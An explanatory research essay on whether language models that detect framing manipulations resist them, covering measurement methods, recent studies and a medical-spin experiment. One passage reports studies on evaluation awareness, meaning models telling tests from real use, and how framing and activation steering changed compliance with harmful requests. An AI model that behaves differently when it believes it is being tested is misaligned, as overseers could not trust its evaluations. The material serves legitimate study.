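# Whether language models that can detect a framing manipulation are less influenced by it

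## Framing, detection and susceptibility: what the question asks

The framing effect is a change in a judgement or choice caused by describing the same facts differently. Psychologists established it in people in the early 1980s, and researchers have since found it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and many automated agents. These systems now compare products, sort news and give advice, often from text whose writers have an interest in the outcome. Here, a framing manipulation is a choice of wording or emphasis that pushes a judgement one way without changing the decision-relevant facts.

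Models can often point out such wording when a user asks them to look for it, but this skill may not make them harder to sway. Anyone who asks a model to check its own answer for bias is assuming that it does. Testing this assumption requires careful definitions, because "noticing a frame" covers several abilities, and a changed answer is a mistake in some cases and reasonable in others.

### The disease problem

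The standard example of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as lives lost.

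| | Lives-saved wording (152 people) | Lives-lost wording (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | "400 people will die": 22% chose it |
| Gamble | 1/3 probability that all 600 live, 2/3 that no one does: 28% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do: 78% chose it |

The two sure options describe the same outcome, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. The two gambles are also equivalent, and the expected number of survivors is 200 in all four options. Yet support for the sure option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

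Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. If *v* is the value a person attaches to an outcome, and we ignore the theory's adjustment of probabilities, then for gains *v*(200) is larger than ⅓ *v*(600), which favours the sure option. For losses, *v*(−400) is worse than ⅔ *v*(−600), which favours the gamble. The wording sets the reference point, because "saved" suggests a baseline where everyone dies and "die" suggests one where no one does.

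The choices break a rule that Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call invariance. Under this rule, two versions of a problem that people recognise as equivalent side by side should also produce the same preference when people see them separately.

### Equivalent frames and frames that select

Invariance applies only where the two versions mean the same thing, and many frames do not meet that condition. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separated equivalency framing effects, which come from logically equivalent phrases such as "5% unemployment" and "95% employment", from emphasis framing effects, which come from directing attention to some relevant considerations at the expense of others. Druckman's example of an emphasis frame is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a matter of free speech or public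 safety.

If a respondent's answer shifts between equivalent frames, the shift is an error whatever the right answer is. The question was the same both times, so at least one answer fails to reflect what the respondent thinks. A shift between emphasis frames is not necessarily an error. A person who becomes less willing to allow the rally after hearing about the risk of violence has responded to a reason, and may have responded well. Kühberger (2023) notes in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that researchers have not counted shifts under emphasis frames as irrational, because the principle of invariance does not cover them. To call one an error, a critic has to show separately that the emphasised material should not have mattered.

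Even frames that are treated as equivalent may differ in meaning. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case the sure options differ. The choice of words can also hint at the speaker's opinion. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters support and one-third do not, where a speaker who cites the first figure may be revealing a favourable view of the policy. Kühberger goes further and rejects the view that the disease problem is a simple demonstration of human irrationality. These objections also apply to language models, which learn from human text and could pick up the same hints. They somewhat weaken the claim that being swayed by a frame is an error, but do little to refute it where the text states all the figures and the speaker's opinion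 is irrelevant to the question.

Most framing research, and probably most framing outside research, involves emphasis. Brugman reports that about nine in ten frames in experiments on political communication were emphasis frames. The definition of a framing manipulation therefore includes them, provided that the facts that should determine the answer are the same in both versions. Whether an experiment meets this condition depends on the task. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) reframed 1,000 real texts in a positive or negative light and collected judgements of their sentiment. All eleven models they tested responded to the reframing much as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52. Since a text's sentiment depends partly on its wording, it is hard to call a changed answer in this task a mistake.

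### Recent models still shift

Rewording a question can greatly shift the choices of 2026-era models even when the facts are supposed to stay the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on a survival vote, 20 times per wording. In both versions, everyone chooses A or B, A is safe, and B is fatal unless enough people pick it. The first wording stresses the individual: you live if you choose A, and you die if you choose B and fewer than half of people choose it. The second stresses the group: if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone lives. Models picked B in 4.3% of trials under the first wording and 68.8% under the second.

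The model families differed a good deal. Mistral's models went from choosing B 0% of the time to 100%, Llama's from 0% to 85%, and DeepSeek's from 25% to 35%. The change in DeepSeek's models was not statistically significant.

Wang and Zhang present the two wordings as logically equivalent and support this with a table of outcomes, but readers of either wording have to infer some of those outcomes. The individual wording never mentions that B-choosers survive when B wins, and the group wording only implies that A-choosers survive when A wins. Each version therefore omits the most attractive fact about one option. The sensible vote also depends on what others will do, and a voter who assumes that everybody has read the same text could reasonably expect more cooperation after the group wording. The 64.5-point gap is strong evidence that wording affects how models vote, but weaker evidence that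 they make a logical mistake.

Shopping advice is a more practical case. Alhamoud's *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* presents FramingBench, a benchmark built around the comparison articles that AI agents retrieve when a user asks for, say, the best magnesium supplement. It applies 19 influence techniques from communication and advertising research to such articles without changing the product specifications, and records how the rankings change. It covers 10 consumer domains and 7 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet. Every model's rankings changed, and the strongest technique put a chosen product in first place in 76% of cases. The techniques mostly change editorial emphasis, so the shifts can't be called errors on the grounds that the original and altered articles are strictly equivalent. There is still a fairly good case for calling them errors, because a user who asks which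 product is best presumably wants an answer based on the products.

*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* also found that standard defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in a document) and other adversarial attacks were largely ineffective. Cleaning the document first, or having the user state the ranking criteria, worked better, neither of which requires the model to notice the manipulation. *FRAGILE*, a benchmark that includes legal judgments and medical triage, varies features such as the vividness of the narration while preserving the facts, and finds that model decisions are highly sensitive to these features.

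### Measuring the shift

Susceptibility is how far a model's answer moves between paired frames, meaning two versions of one item that differ only in the frame. For a choice, Wang and Zhang compute it as a difference in probabilities:

ΔP = P(B | group wording) − P(B | individual wording) = 0.688 − 0.043 = 0.645

When the answer is a rating, susceptibility is the difference between the average ratings under the two frames. Resistance means giving the same answer under both frames, whether or not the model noticed the frame. It does not prove good judgement, since a model that always answered A would have a susceptibility of zero.

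Accuracy is also a separate quantity. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, rephrasing each question in many ways that leaned towards a right or wrong answer. A model could have strong average accuracy and still almost never answer every phrasing of the same case correctly. This standard is severe, because a yes-or-no case in the benchmark has more than 54 phrasings, and a model that made purely random errors in 5% of its answers would get 54 phrasings all right only about 6% of the time. Even so, a high average on single phrasings does not show that the phrasing is harmless.

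### Three things "noticing" can mean

Suppose a hospital manager gives a model a memo about a new operation and asks it to rate from 1 to 10 whether to adopt the operation. The memo has two versions, which are identical except that the first has the sentence "nine in ten patients recover without complications" and the second has "one in ten patients suffers complications". The model gives an 8 after the first version and a 5 after the second, so it is susceptible to framing on this item.

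Prompted detection means that a model correctly says a text is slanted when asked directly. For example, the manager gives the model the first memo and asks whether its wording favours one side, and the model replies that the memo presents the result only as a success rate. This mainly tests reading, and the question tells the model what to look for.

Spontaneous detection means mentioning the slant while doing another task. For example, the manager asks only for the rating, and while working it out, the model remarks that the memo leads with the favourable figure and that one patient in ten does badly. An answer that doesn't mention the slant is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed it and left it out.

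Self-attribution is correctly saying that the frame changed one's own answer. After the model gives its 8, the manager asks whether the wording influenced the rating, and the model says that it did and that the other wording would have lowered the number. The model can't confirm this by reading the memo carefully, because the evidence is the 5 it gives to the other version, which it normally hasn't seen. A model could therefore be excellent at prompted detection and very poor at self-attribution. A user who asks a model "are you biased here?" is asking for self-attribution, but the evidence offered for trusting the answer is often a score on prompted detection.

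### Four outcomes for one item

Once an experimenter has chosen a kind of detection and tested both frames, each item falls into one of four cells. The hospital memo can illustrate all four.

| | Answer shifted | Answer unmoved |
|---|---|---|
| Frame noticed | The model points out the one-sided figure, yet gives 8 and 5 | The model points it out and gives 6 both times |
| Frame missed | The model sees nothing odd and gives 8 and 5 | The model sees nothing odd and gives 6 both times |

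Two cells fit the ordinary expectation that a model either detects the frame and resists it or misses the frame and is influenced by it. The top-left cell is detection without resistance, and Zhou and Zhang (2026) report something close to it in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. They showed four Chinese models 29 pairs of real news headlines, one objective and one manipulative in each pair. On average, every model rated the manipulative headlines as more misleading, by 0.59 to 1.32 points on a five-point scale, and the events under those headlines as more severe, by 0.19 to 0.54 points. These averages come from two separate rating tasks, so they show that a model can rate a set of headlines as more misleading and still be influenced by the set, but not that it was influenced by the particular headlines it had rated as misleading.

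The bottom-right cell, resistance without detection, gets less attention but can easily occur. A model might routinely convert both memos into the same complication rate without remarking on the wording. It might also rate every operation a 6, whichever memo it reads. Finding cases in both unexpected cells, detection without resistance and resistance without detection, is called a double dissociation.

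### Does noticing protect?

People commonly assume that detecting a frame reduces its influence, because a frame works by going unnoticed and a reader who spots it can correct for it. Some of Wang and Zhang's data fit this view. The share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% between the wordings in responses with visible step-by-step reasoning, and from 5.4% to 81.1% in the rest. That comparison was exploratory and not randomised, so the models that show their reasoning may differ in other ways. It also doesn't show whether the models recognised the frame in their reasoning.

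People also sometimes choose better once they see through the way a choice is presented. In one problem, Kahneman and Tversky offered two monetary choices together, and 73% of respondents picked a combination that was strictly worse than one they had turned down. When the experimenters added up the combinations for another group, all 86 people chose the better one. However, adding up the combinations for people is much more help than giving them a warning.

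The rival claim, that detection and susceptibility are independent, also has a human precedent. Kahneman and Tversky describe people who noticed that they had answered the two versions of the disease problem inconsistently. The conflict puzzled them, and even after rereading the problems they still wanted the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, while also wanting to be consistent. Framing effects, Kahneman and Tversky wrote, "resemble perceptual illusions more than computational errors." A person who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer. Kahneman and Tversky gave no counts for this observation, and models need not share this weakness. In related work on faulty arguments, however, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Detection* that models show a "cognition–behavior gap" in interactive settings.

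"Independent" can mean more than one thing here. It may mean only that a model can sometimes detect a frame without resisting it, or resist one without detecting it. Clear examples of both are enough to show this, and noticing might still help on average. It may also mean that a model shifts just as often on frames it notices as on frames it misses, which only a statistical test over many items can support. If the abilities are independent only in the first sense, a model that flags the hospital manager's memo may still be somewhat more likely to have given a sound rating. If they are statistically independent, the flag is informative about the memo but is no evidence of whether the 8 would have been a 5.

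## How to measure the two separately and test for independence

Detection and susceptibility can be independent at one level but not at another, so anyone who calls them independent has to say what is varying. Item-level independence means that a model shifts just as often on the frames it detects as on the frames it misses. Model-level independence means that models with better detection are neither more nor less susceptible than models with worse detection. Causal independence means that improving or damaging a model's detection does not change its susceptibility.

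| Claim | Design that tests it |
|---|---|
| Item-level | Give one model many framed items, score detection and shift on each, and compare the shifts on detected and missed items |
| Model-level | Give many models the same items, and correlate their detection scores with their average susceptibility |
| Causal | Change detection on a random half of the trials, confirm that it did change, and compare susceptibility between the halves |

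Users need the item-level result to know whether a flag is informative about the answer next to it, and developers need the causal result to know whether training a model to spot slant will also make its answers less influenced by it.

Detection and influence can be independent within each model but correlated across models. Suppose model A detects 90 of 100 frames and shifts on 20% of items, while model B detects 30 of 100 and shifts on 70%, and neither model's shift rate depends on whether it detected the frame. Because the model that detects more frames also shifts less, pooling all 200 items gives a shift rate of about 33% for detected items and 64% for missed ones. This makes detection seem protective, although it made no difference in either model. The analysis therefore has to keep models separate or give each its own baseline.

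To test whether detecting a manipulation makes a model less susceptible to it, an experiment has to change detection and little else, which is hard to do. The easiest change to try is a warning in the prompt, but a warning may also make the model more careful in general, so any fall in susceptibility could come from that caution instead of from detection. A result with no fall is easier to interpret. If detection rises from 40% to 90% and susceptibility stays the same, the added detection probably had no effect on it, unless the warning had a second effect that canceled the benefit.

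### One hundred framed items

Suppose a model reads 100 framed items, detects the frame in 70 and shifts its answer on 40. If detection and shifting are independent, it shifts on 40% of the detected items (28) and 40% of the missed ones (12). Very different patterns could also produce the totals of 70 and 40.

| Pattern | Detected and shifted | Missed and shifted | Shift rate if detected | Shift rate if missed |
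|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 28 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 40% | 40% |
| Less shifting when detected | 10 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 14% | 100% |
| More shifting when detected | 40 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 57% | 0% |

A study that reports only a 70% detection rate and a 40% susceptibility rate shows that detection and susceptibility coexist in one model. Readers can't tell from these two rates whether they are independent or strongly related in either direction. Zhou and Zhang's averages for news headlines have this limitation.

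If a model detects the framing in 70 of 100 items and its answers shift on 40 of the same items, at least 10 items must be both detected and shifted, because 70 and 40 add up to 110. Totals that add up to more than the number of items therefore prove that a model can detect a framing and still be influenced by it, but they don't show how detection and susceptibility are related.

The quantity to report is the difference in shift rate between detected and missed items. It is 0 points in the first row of the table, −86 in the second and +57 in the third.

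### Scoring the shift

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If a model says yes to an item half the time under either frame, the frame has no effect, but with one run per frame the two answers will still differ half the time. Counting changed answers would record these differences as shifts. Running each version many times and subtracting one rate of yes answers from the other gives a better estimate. Even with 20 runs per frame, the standard error of the difference for this item is about 16 percentage points, so it is safer to analyse the sizes of the shifts than to sort items into "shifted" and "unmoved" at a cut-off.

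Running the same items more times does not replace adding new items. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers from ten models about 20 moral dilemmas, but each comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas. Because the extra answers only make the estimate for each dilemma steadier, Huang computes the margins of error by resampling dilemmas.

Huang also gives a formula that separates how hard a frame pushes from how much the answer moves:

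P± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the same choice under the two versions of a question, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's own leaning on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, which Huang estimates from separate numerical ratings. m is the strength of the frame, in the same units as θ. s describes how gradually the model switches choices as its leaning changes, so a small s means an abrupt switch.

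Suppose m = 0.1 and s = 0.2. When the model is evenly split on a dilemma (θ = 0), the two probabilities are σ(0.5) = 62% and σ(−0.5) = 38%, so the frame shifts the probability by about 24 percentage points. When the model clearly leans one way (θ = 0.6), they are σ(3.5) = 97% and σ(2.5) = 92%, so the same frame shifts it by only about 5 points. The probabilities depend only on the ratios θ/s and m/s, so m = 0.5 and s = 1 would give the same two shifts at θ = 0 and θ = 3, if the scale went that far.

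A small average shift can therefore mean different things. GPT-5.4-mini, run without reasoning, was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had an m of about zero, so it was robust to the choice of answer word. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas, and according to the fit, its small average shift came from two large pushes in opposite directions. For Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was so small (0.03) that Huang could not estimate m precisely.

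The formula also shows why comparing detected and missed items can mislead. If a model tends to detect frames on subjects where it already has a firm view, its answers will shift less on the items it detects, even when m is identical in both groups. Detection would then look protective even though the firm view caused the smaller shift. A fair comparison matches the items on θ or estimates m separately for each group.

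Huang varied how the question was asked, such as whether it said "approve" or "oppose" and which option came first, but not the story. Applying the formula to slanted text goes beyond that test and assumes that a frame pushes equally hard in both directions. The basic point, that undecided answers are easier to move, should still hold.

### Scoring detection

A model that calls every text slanted will detect every framing manipulation it meets. To deny it credit, an experimenter has to include neutral texts and count false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people picking out faint signals, then splits performance into two numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to language models deciding when to act:

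d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

H is the hit rate, the share of slanted texts that the model labels slanted, and FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of neutral texts that it labels slanted. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of text apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the model requires to label a text slanted, and a positive value means a bias against that label.

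A model that flags 90% of slanted texts and 80% of neutral ones has a d′ of 0.44 and a c of −1.06. A model that flags 70% of slanted texts and 10% of neutral ones has fewer hits but a higher d′, 1.81, and a c of 0.38. The model that always answers "slanted" has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is zero after the usual small correction for rates of exactly 100%.

Other common scores, such as F1, mix the two quantities. Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *Decoding News Narratives*, asked GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated, whether headlines about gun violence were framed. Its F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are right, was 20.5. Adding a definition of framing to the prompt raised it to 51.6. The published figures imply that the hit rate rose from about 12% to 44% and the false alarm rate from 7% to 25%. d′ rose only from about 0.3 to 0.5,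 while c fell from about 1.3 to 0.4, so most of the improvement came from the model labelling headlines as framed more readily. Something similar can happen with people. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), seeing a gauge of a text's bias improved readers' later F1 scores at marking biased words but had no significant effect on d′.

The neutral texts also have to be hard enough to classify. Pastorino and colleagues found that GPT-4 often mistook emotional language for framing, so a set of dry neutral texts would have hidden its main error. The test set should include neutral texts with emotional language and framed texts without it.

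The wording of the detection question is another source of bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Those models are at least a generation old, but Huang found some bias from the form of the question in every 2026 configuration tested. An experimenter can ask "is this text slanted?" on half the trials and "is this text neutral?" on the rest, and vary the order and labels of the options. It may be simpler to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model classify the reply. When Huang did this for moral choices, two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers.

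The criterion also affects which items count as missed. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured how well models distinguish AI-written from human texts, and told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This should move the criterion without changing sensitivity. Similarly, telling a model that most of the texts are slanted would turn many "missed" items into "detected" ones, even though the model had picked up nothing more from them. For item-level tests, a graded score for how slanted the model finds each text is therefore better than a single yes or no. The sensitivity measure d′ describes a whole set of texts, so it can't score individual ones, but it suits comparisons between models or between experimental conditions.

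The formula for d′ assumes that evidence varies equally for slanted and neutral texts. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models over 168,000 trials of factual judgement and found that this assumption failed for all of them. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not require this assumption. It is the probability that a randomly chosen slanted text gets a higher slant score than a randomly chosen neutral one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

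### When finding no difference is evidence of independence

Suppose the 100 items show a 40% shift rate in both groups, exactly as independence predicts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −21 to +21 points, so the result is compatible with detection halving the shift rate or raising it. A non-significant difference, on its own, often means only that the study was small.

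An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of independence. The researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, say anything under 10 points, and claims independence only if the data rule out larger differences in both directions. With the split and shift rate used here, a study would need nearly 1,000 items to have an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero.

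A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. By the convention in *Interocular suppression prevents interference in a flanker task*, a factor below 1/3 for "there is an effect" over "there is none" counts as substantial evidence of no effect, and a factor from 1/3 to 3 is inconclusive. The factor depends on the effect size that the first hypothesis predicts, so the researcher has to state and justify that size.

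Neither method accounts for noisy measurements, which can make related abilities look independent. If one detection label in five were wrong in the earlier example, where 10 detected and 30 missed items shifted, the experimenter would see shifts on 14 of the 62 items labeled "detected" (23%) and 26 of the 38 labeled "missed" (68%). The gap would shrink from 86 points to 45, and it would disappear if the labels were no better than coin flips.

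Psychologists who study unconscious perception have dealt with this problem for decades, because they also compare what people report noticing with what influences them. Shanks, Malejka and Vadillo (2021), in *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes*, describe how Malejka and colleagues, in a separate paper, reanalysed two experiments on suppressing memories. Across the two experiments combined, awareness of a cue and the cue's effect had a correlation of −0.09. The reliability of the awareness measure, meaning how well one half of the test predicted the other, was only 0.15, against 0.65 for the effect. Random error shrinks a correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

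r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Here the factor is about 0.31, so even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of just 0.31. The corrected estimate was −0.28, with a confidence interval from −1.00 to 0.47, and the Bayes factor favoured no correlation by only 1.8 to 1.

Even a large sample can fail to show whether two abilities are related. Shanks and colleagues also describe pooled data from more than 1,400 people on contextual cuing, in which people search faster through layouts they have seen before. The correlation between this benefit and awareness of the repeated layouts was 0.04, or 0.10 after correcting for unreliability, with values up to 0.23 still possible. Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes* that we should expect very low correlations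 in this task even if the underlying abilities are perfectly related.

Selecting only the cases that seem unaware doesn't solve the problem. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2017) argues that a group chosen for low awareness scores includes many cases that scored low by chance, so their scores would rise towards the average on a second test. The same weakness applies to selecting frames that a model seemed to miss and showing that they still shift its answers. A researcher can check for this by running the detection test twice, using the first result to sort the items and the second to measure detection.

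Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times without the fatigue or learning that repetition causes in human volunteers. They can therefore mostly fix low item-level reliability by paying for more repetitions. Adding more models is harder. With ten models, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.63 to 0.63, and narrowing it to ±0.1 would take nearly 400 models.

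### Controls that keep the two scores apart

The detection question and the judgement task belong in separate conversations. Asking the detection question first in a shared conversation alerts the model to the slant, so the experiment measures the effect of a warning. If the judgement comes first, the model may defend its answer by calling the text fair. The two frames also need separate conversations, because otherwise the model can compare them. Huang sent every question as a fresh request, so the model could not use its earlier answers to stay consistent. If a study needs both tasks in one conversation, randomising their order at least shows how much one affects the other.

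Items should also be new, but with the same structure as the famous ones. A model's training data probably contains the disease problem many times, along with explanations of the trick, so the model can name the frame and answer consistently from memory. If a test mixed famous and unfamiliar items, detection and resistance would then be correlated because familiarity raises both.

If slanted and neutral texts also differ in layout, length or style, a detection score may reflect those differences instead of the slant. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows this problem in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The study trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but the probe learned the format instead. It labelled 98.8%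 of the benchmark questions as evaluation, but it also labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests that way once another model had rewritten them in benchmark format, such as multiple choice. It missed every test prompt written in a casual style. After training on data in which format and purpose varied separately, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the reformatted requests and caught all the casual test prompts. The study used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its design suits framing. An experimenter can write slanted and neutral texts in both plain and promotional styles and check whether the detection score follows the slant or the style.

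*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) applied the same crossed design to the answers of open models. The best of 37 models had an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, while the best score on the crossed texts was 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Nayan and colleagues also tested how much models' compliance with harmful requests changed when the request was framed differently, such as by presenting it as hypothetical or saying that a grader would assess the answer. To measure background noise, they ran harmless prompts in identical pairs and found that compliance differed by 0.14 percentage points on average. Models that were better at detecting evaluations in ordinary transcripts tended to be less affected by the framing, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

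A more capable model may be better at both tasks, which could produce such a correlation without any direct link between them. The correlation was still −0.77 after correcting for model size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone, which makes size an unlikely explanation. But size is a crude measure of capability, and accuracy on neutral versions of the items would be a better one. The 37 entries also come from only seven families, and some are the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, so they carry less information than 37 unrelated models would. *Represented but misread* treats the model family as the unit of analysis for this reason.

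This is fairly strong evidence that some form of detection is related to susceptibility across models, though detecting a test is different from detecting a slant. The result also depends on how one measures detection. Scores on the crossed texts were unrelated to scores on the ordinary transcripts (−0.18) and had no significant correlation with susceptibility. Most models scored near chance on the crossed texts, leaving little real variation to correlate, so this null result is weak evidence for independence.

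Nayan and colleagues also ran a causal test using steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a pattern associated with evaluation reduced the AUROC for detecting tests by 0.12 and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. A random pattern had neither effect. However, the steered model was also more likely to label any input a test, and it mislabeled 83% of real conversations, up from 67%. Harmful requests could have succeeded more often because of this general bias rather than because the model was worse at telling tests from real conversations. Steering experiments on framing would need to report d′ and c separately to distinguish these explanations.

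### What a dissociation can prove

Double dissociation comes from neuropsychology, which studies the effects of brain injury on the mind. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea to the physician Bouillaud, who wrote in 1825 that two activities are separate if each can be disrupted in isolation. In the classical case, one patient fails task A and does well on task B, and another patient does the reverse. A single dissociation has only one of these patients and is weaker evidence, because the failed task might just be harder.

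Scoring errors can create a false double dissociation for framing, in which the model appears to detect some frames without resisting them and resist others without detecting them. In the example where one detection label in five was wrong, the model had actually shifted on every frame it missed. The wrong labels moved 12 items the model had detected and resisted into the "missed" group, so it appeared to resist frames it hadn't detected. Repeating the detection test on those 12 items would reveal most of these errors.

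Another mistake is to infer that two results differ because one is significant and the other is not. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* criticises brain-imaging studies in which researchers found a clear effect in the brain but no significant awareness, and inferred that the brain measure was more sensitive without comparing the two directly. A framing study would repeat the error if it averaged the shift over hundreds of runs, asked the detection question only once, and concluded that the frame influenced the model without being detected.

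Even accurate scores can mislead when the two tasks differ in difficulty. Bates and colleagues describe two imaginary patients who have lost 25% and 70% of the same mental resource. As the resource shrinks, performance on one task falls steadily, while performance on the other stays high at first and then collapses. The mildly affected patient does better on the second task than on the first, and the severely affected patient does the reverse. Loss of a single resource can therefore produce what looks like a double dissociation. Strong and weak language models could show the same pattern if detection scores stay near the maximum until a model is quite weak, while resistance declines steadily.

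The mildly affected patient still does at least as well as the other on both tasks, so a better test is to look for two models that each outperform the other on one task. If model A detects more than model B on the same items, while B resists more than A, no single ability that improves both scores can explain the result. The difference has to recur when the experimenter repeats both tests. It is also more informative when detection and resistance are closely correlated across models, because models with average detection and poor resistance would be common if the correlation were weak.

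Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't prove that a model has separate systems for detecting and resisting a framing manipulation. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. The same digestive system handles both foods, with differences only in some fine chemical detail. Likewise, a model could use nearly all the same machinery to detect a slant and to answer under its influence. A user deciding whether to trust a model's flag doesn't need to settle that question, because the flag's value depends on how often detection and resistance occur without each other.

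## Medical abstracts with spin: both abilities measured in 22 models

In medical research, spin is reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the trial's results support. Typically, a trial finds no significant difference on its main measure, and the abstract mostly discusses a secondary measure that came out well. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 22 language models could detect spin and how much it changed their judgements of the same texts. This is the most direct comparison of prompted detection and susceptibility so far. Spin shifted the judgements of models that were good at detecting it about as much as those of models that could hardly detect it.

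### Thirty cancer trials, each reported twice

The texts come from an experiment on clinicians that Boutron and colleagues published in 2014. They collected the abstracts of 30 randomised trials of cancer treatments. None of the trials had found a statistically significant difference on its primary outcome, the main test of whether the treatment worked, but every abstract had spin that overstated the benefit. A researcher rewrote each abstract without spin, staying within 25 words of the original length, and a second researcher checked the result. Both versions used names like "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that readers could not rely on what they had heard about a drug.

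According to the experiment's registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, 10 of the 30 abstracts had a high level of spin, meaning that their conclusions did not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome. The other 20 had a low level.

Three hundred clinicians each read one abstract and rated from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports an average rating of 3.6 for the versions with spin and 2.9 for those without. The difference was 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35.

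Yun and colleagues gave the models the same 60 abstracts and the clinicians' five questions, each answered from 0 to 10. The questions covered the benefit to patients, the rigour of the study's methods, the study's importance, interest in reading the full article, and interest in running another trial. Yun and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate prompt, whether each abstract contained spin, yes or no. That prompt gave the models a good deal of help by defining spin and including examples, such as emphasising a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients.

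Seven of the models were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight were general open models, and seven were open models specialised in biomedicine. All date from 2024 or earlier. For each model, Yun and colleagues fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × spin

The variable "spin" is 1 for a spun abstract and 0 for an unspun one, so β₁ is the average rating of the spun versions minus the average rating of the unspun ones. This difference is the model's susceptibility, in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

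### Good detection alongside a large shift

The average detection accuracy was 0.67, where guessing would give 0.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 and GPT-4o Mini 0.85, while the models close to 0.50 gave the same label to every abstract. The biomedical models averaged 0.63, about the same as the general open models (0.64) and below the proprietary ones (0.75).

The models' average gap in rated benefit was 3.38 points, nearly five times the clinicians' 0.71. Individual models' gaps ranged from 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B, which sometimes failed to give a valid rating, to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. Every model's gap was larger than the clinicians', although BioMedGPT's was within the clinicians' confidence interval.

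Spin influenced lay readers more than it influenced cancer specialists. In Boutron, *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, patients and caregivers read news stories about drug studies, and spin raised their ratings of benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points, depending on the type of study. The comparison is loose because the news stories were different texts, but it suggests that the models' average shift is closer to the public's than to the specialists'.

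Averages like these can hide which abstracts a model shifted on, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores are extreme enough to show that it was influenced by spin in abstracts it had correctly labelled as spun. An accuracy of 0.97 on 60 abstracts means two mistakes, so the model classified both versions correctly in at least 28 of the 30 pairs. Its average benefit gap of 2.50 points adds up to 75 points over all the pairs. Two pairs could contribute at most 20 of those points, because the scale only goes up to 10. The other 28 pairs therefore contributed at least 55 points, or nearly 2 points each on average.

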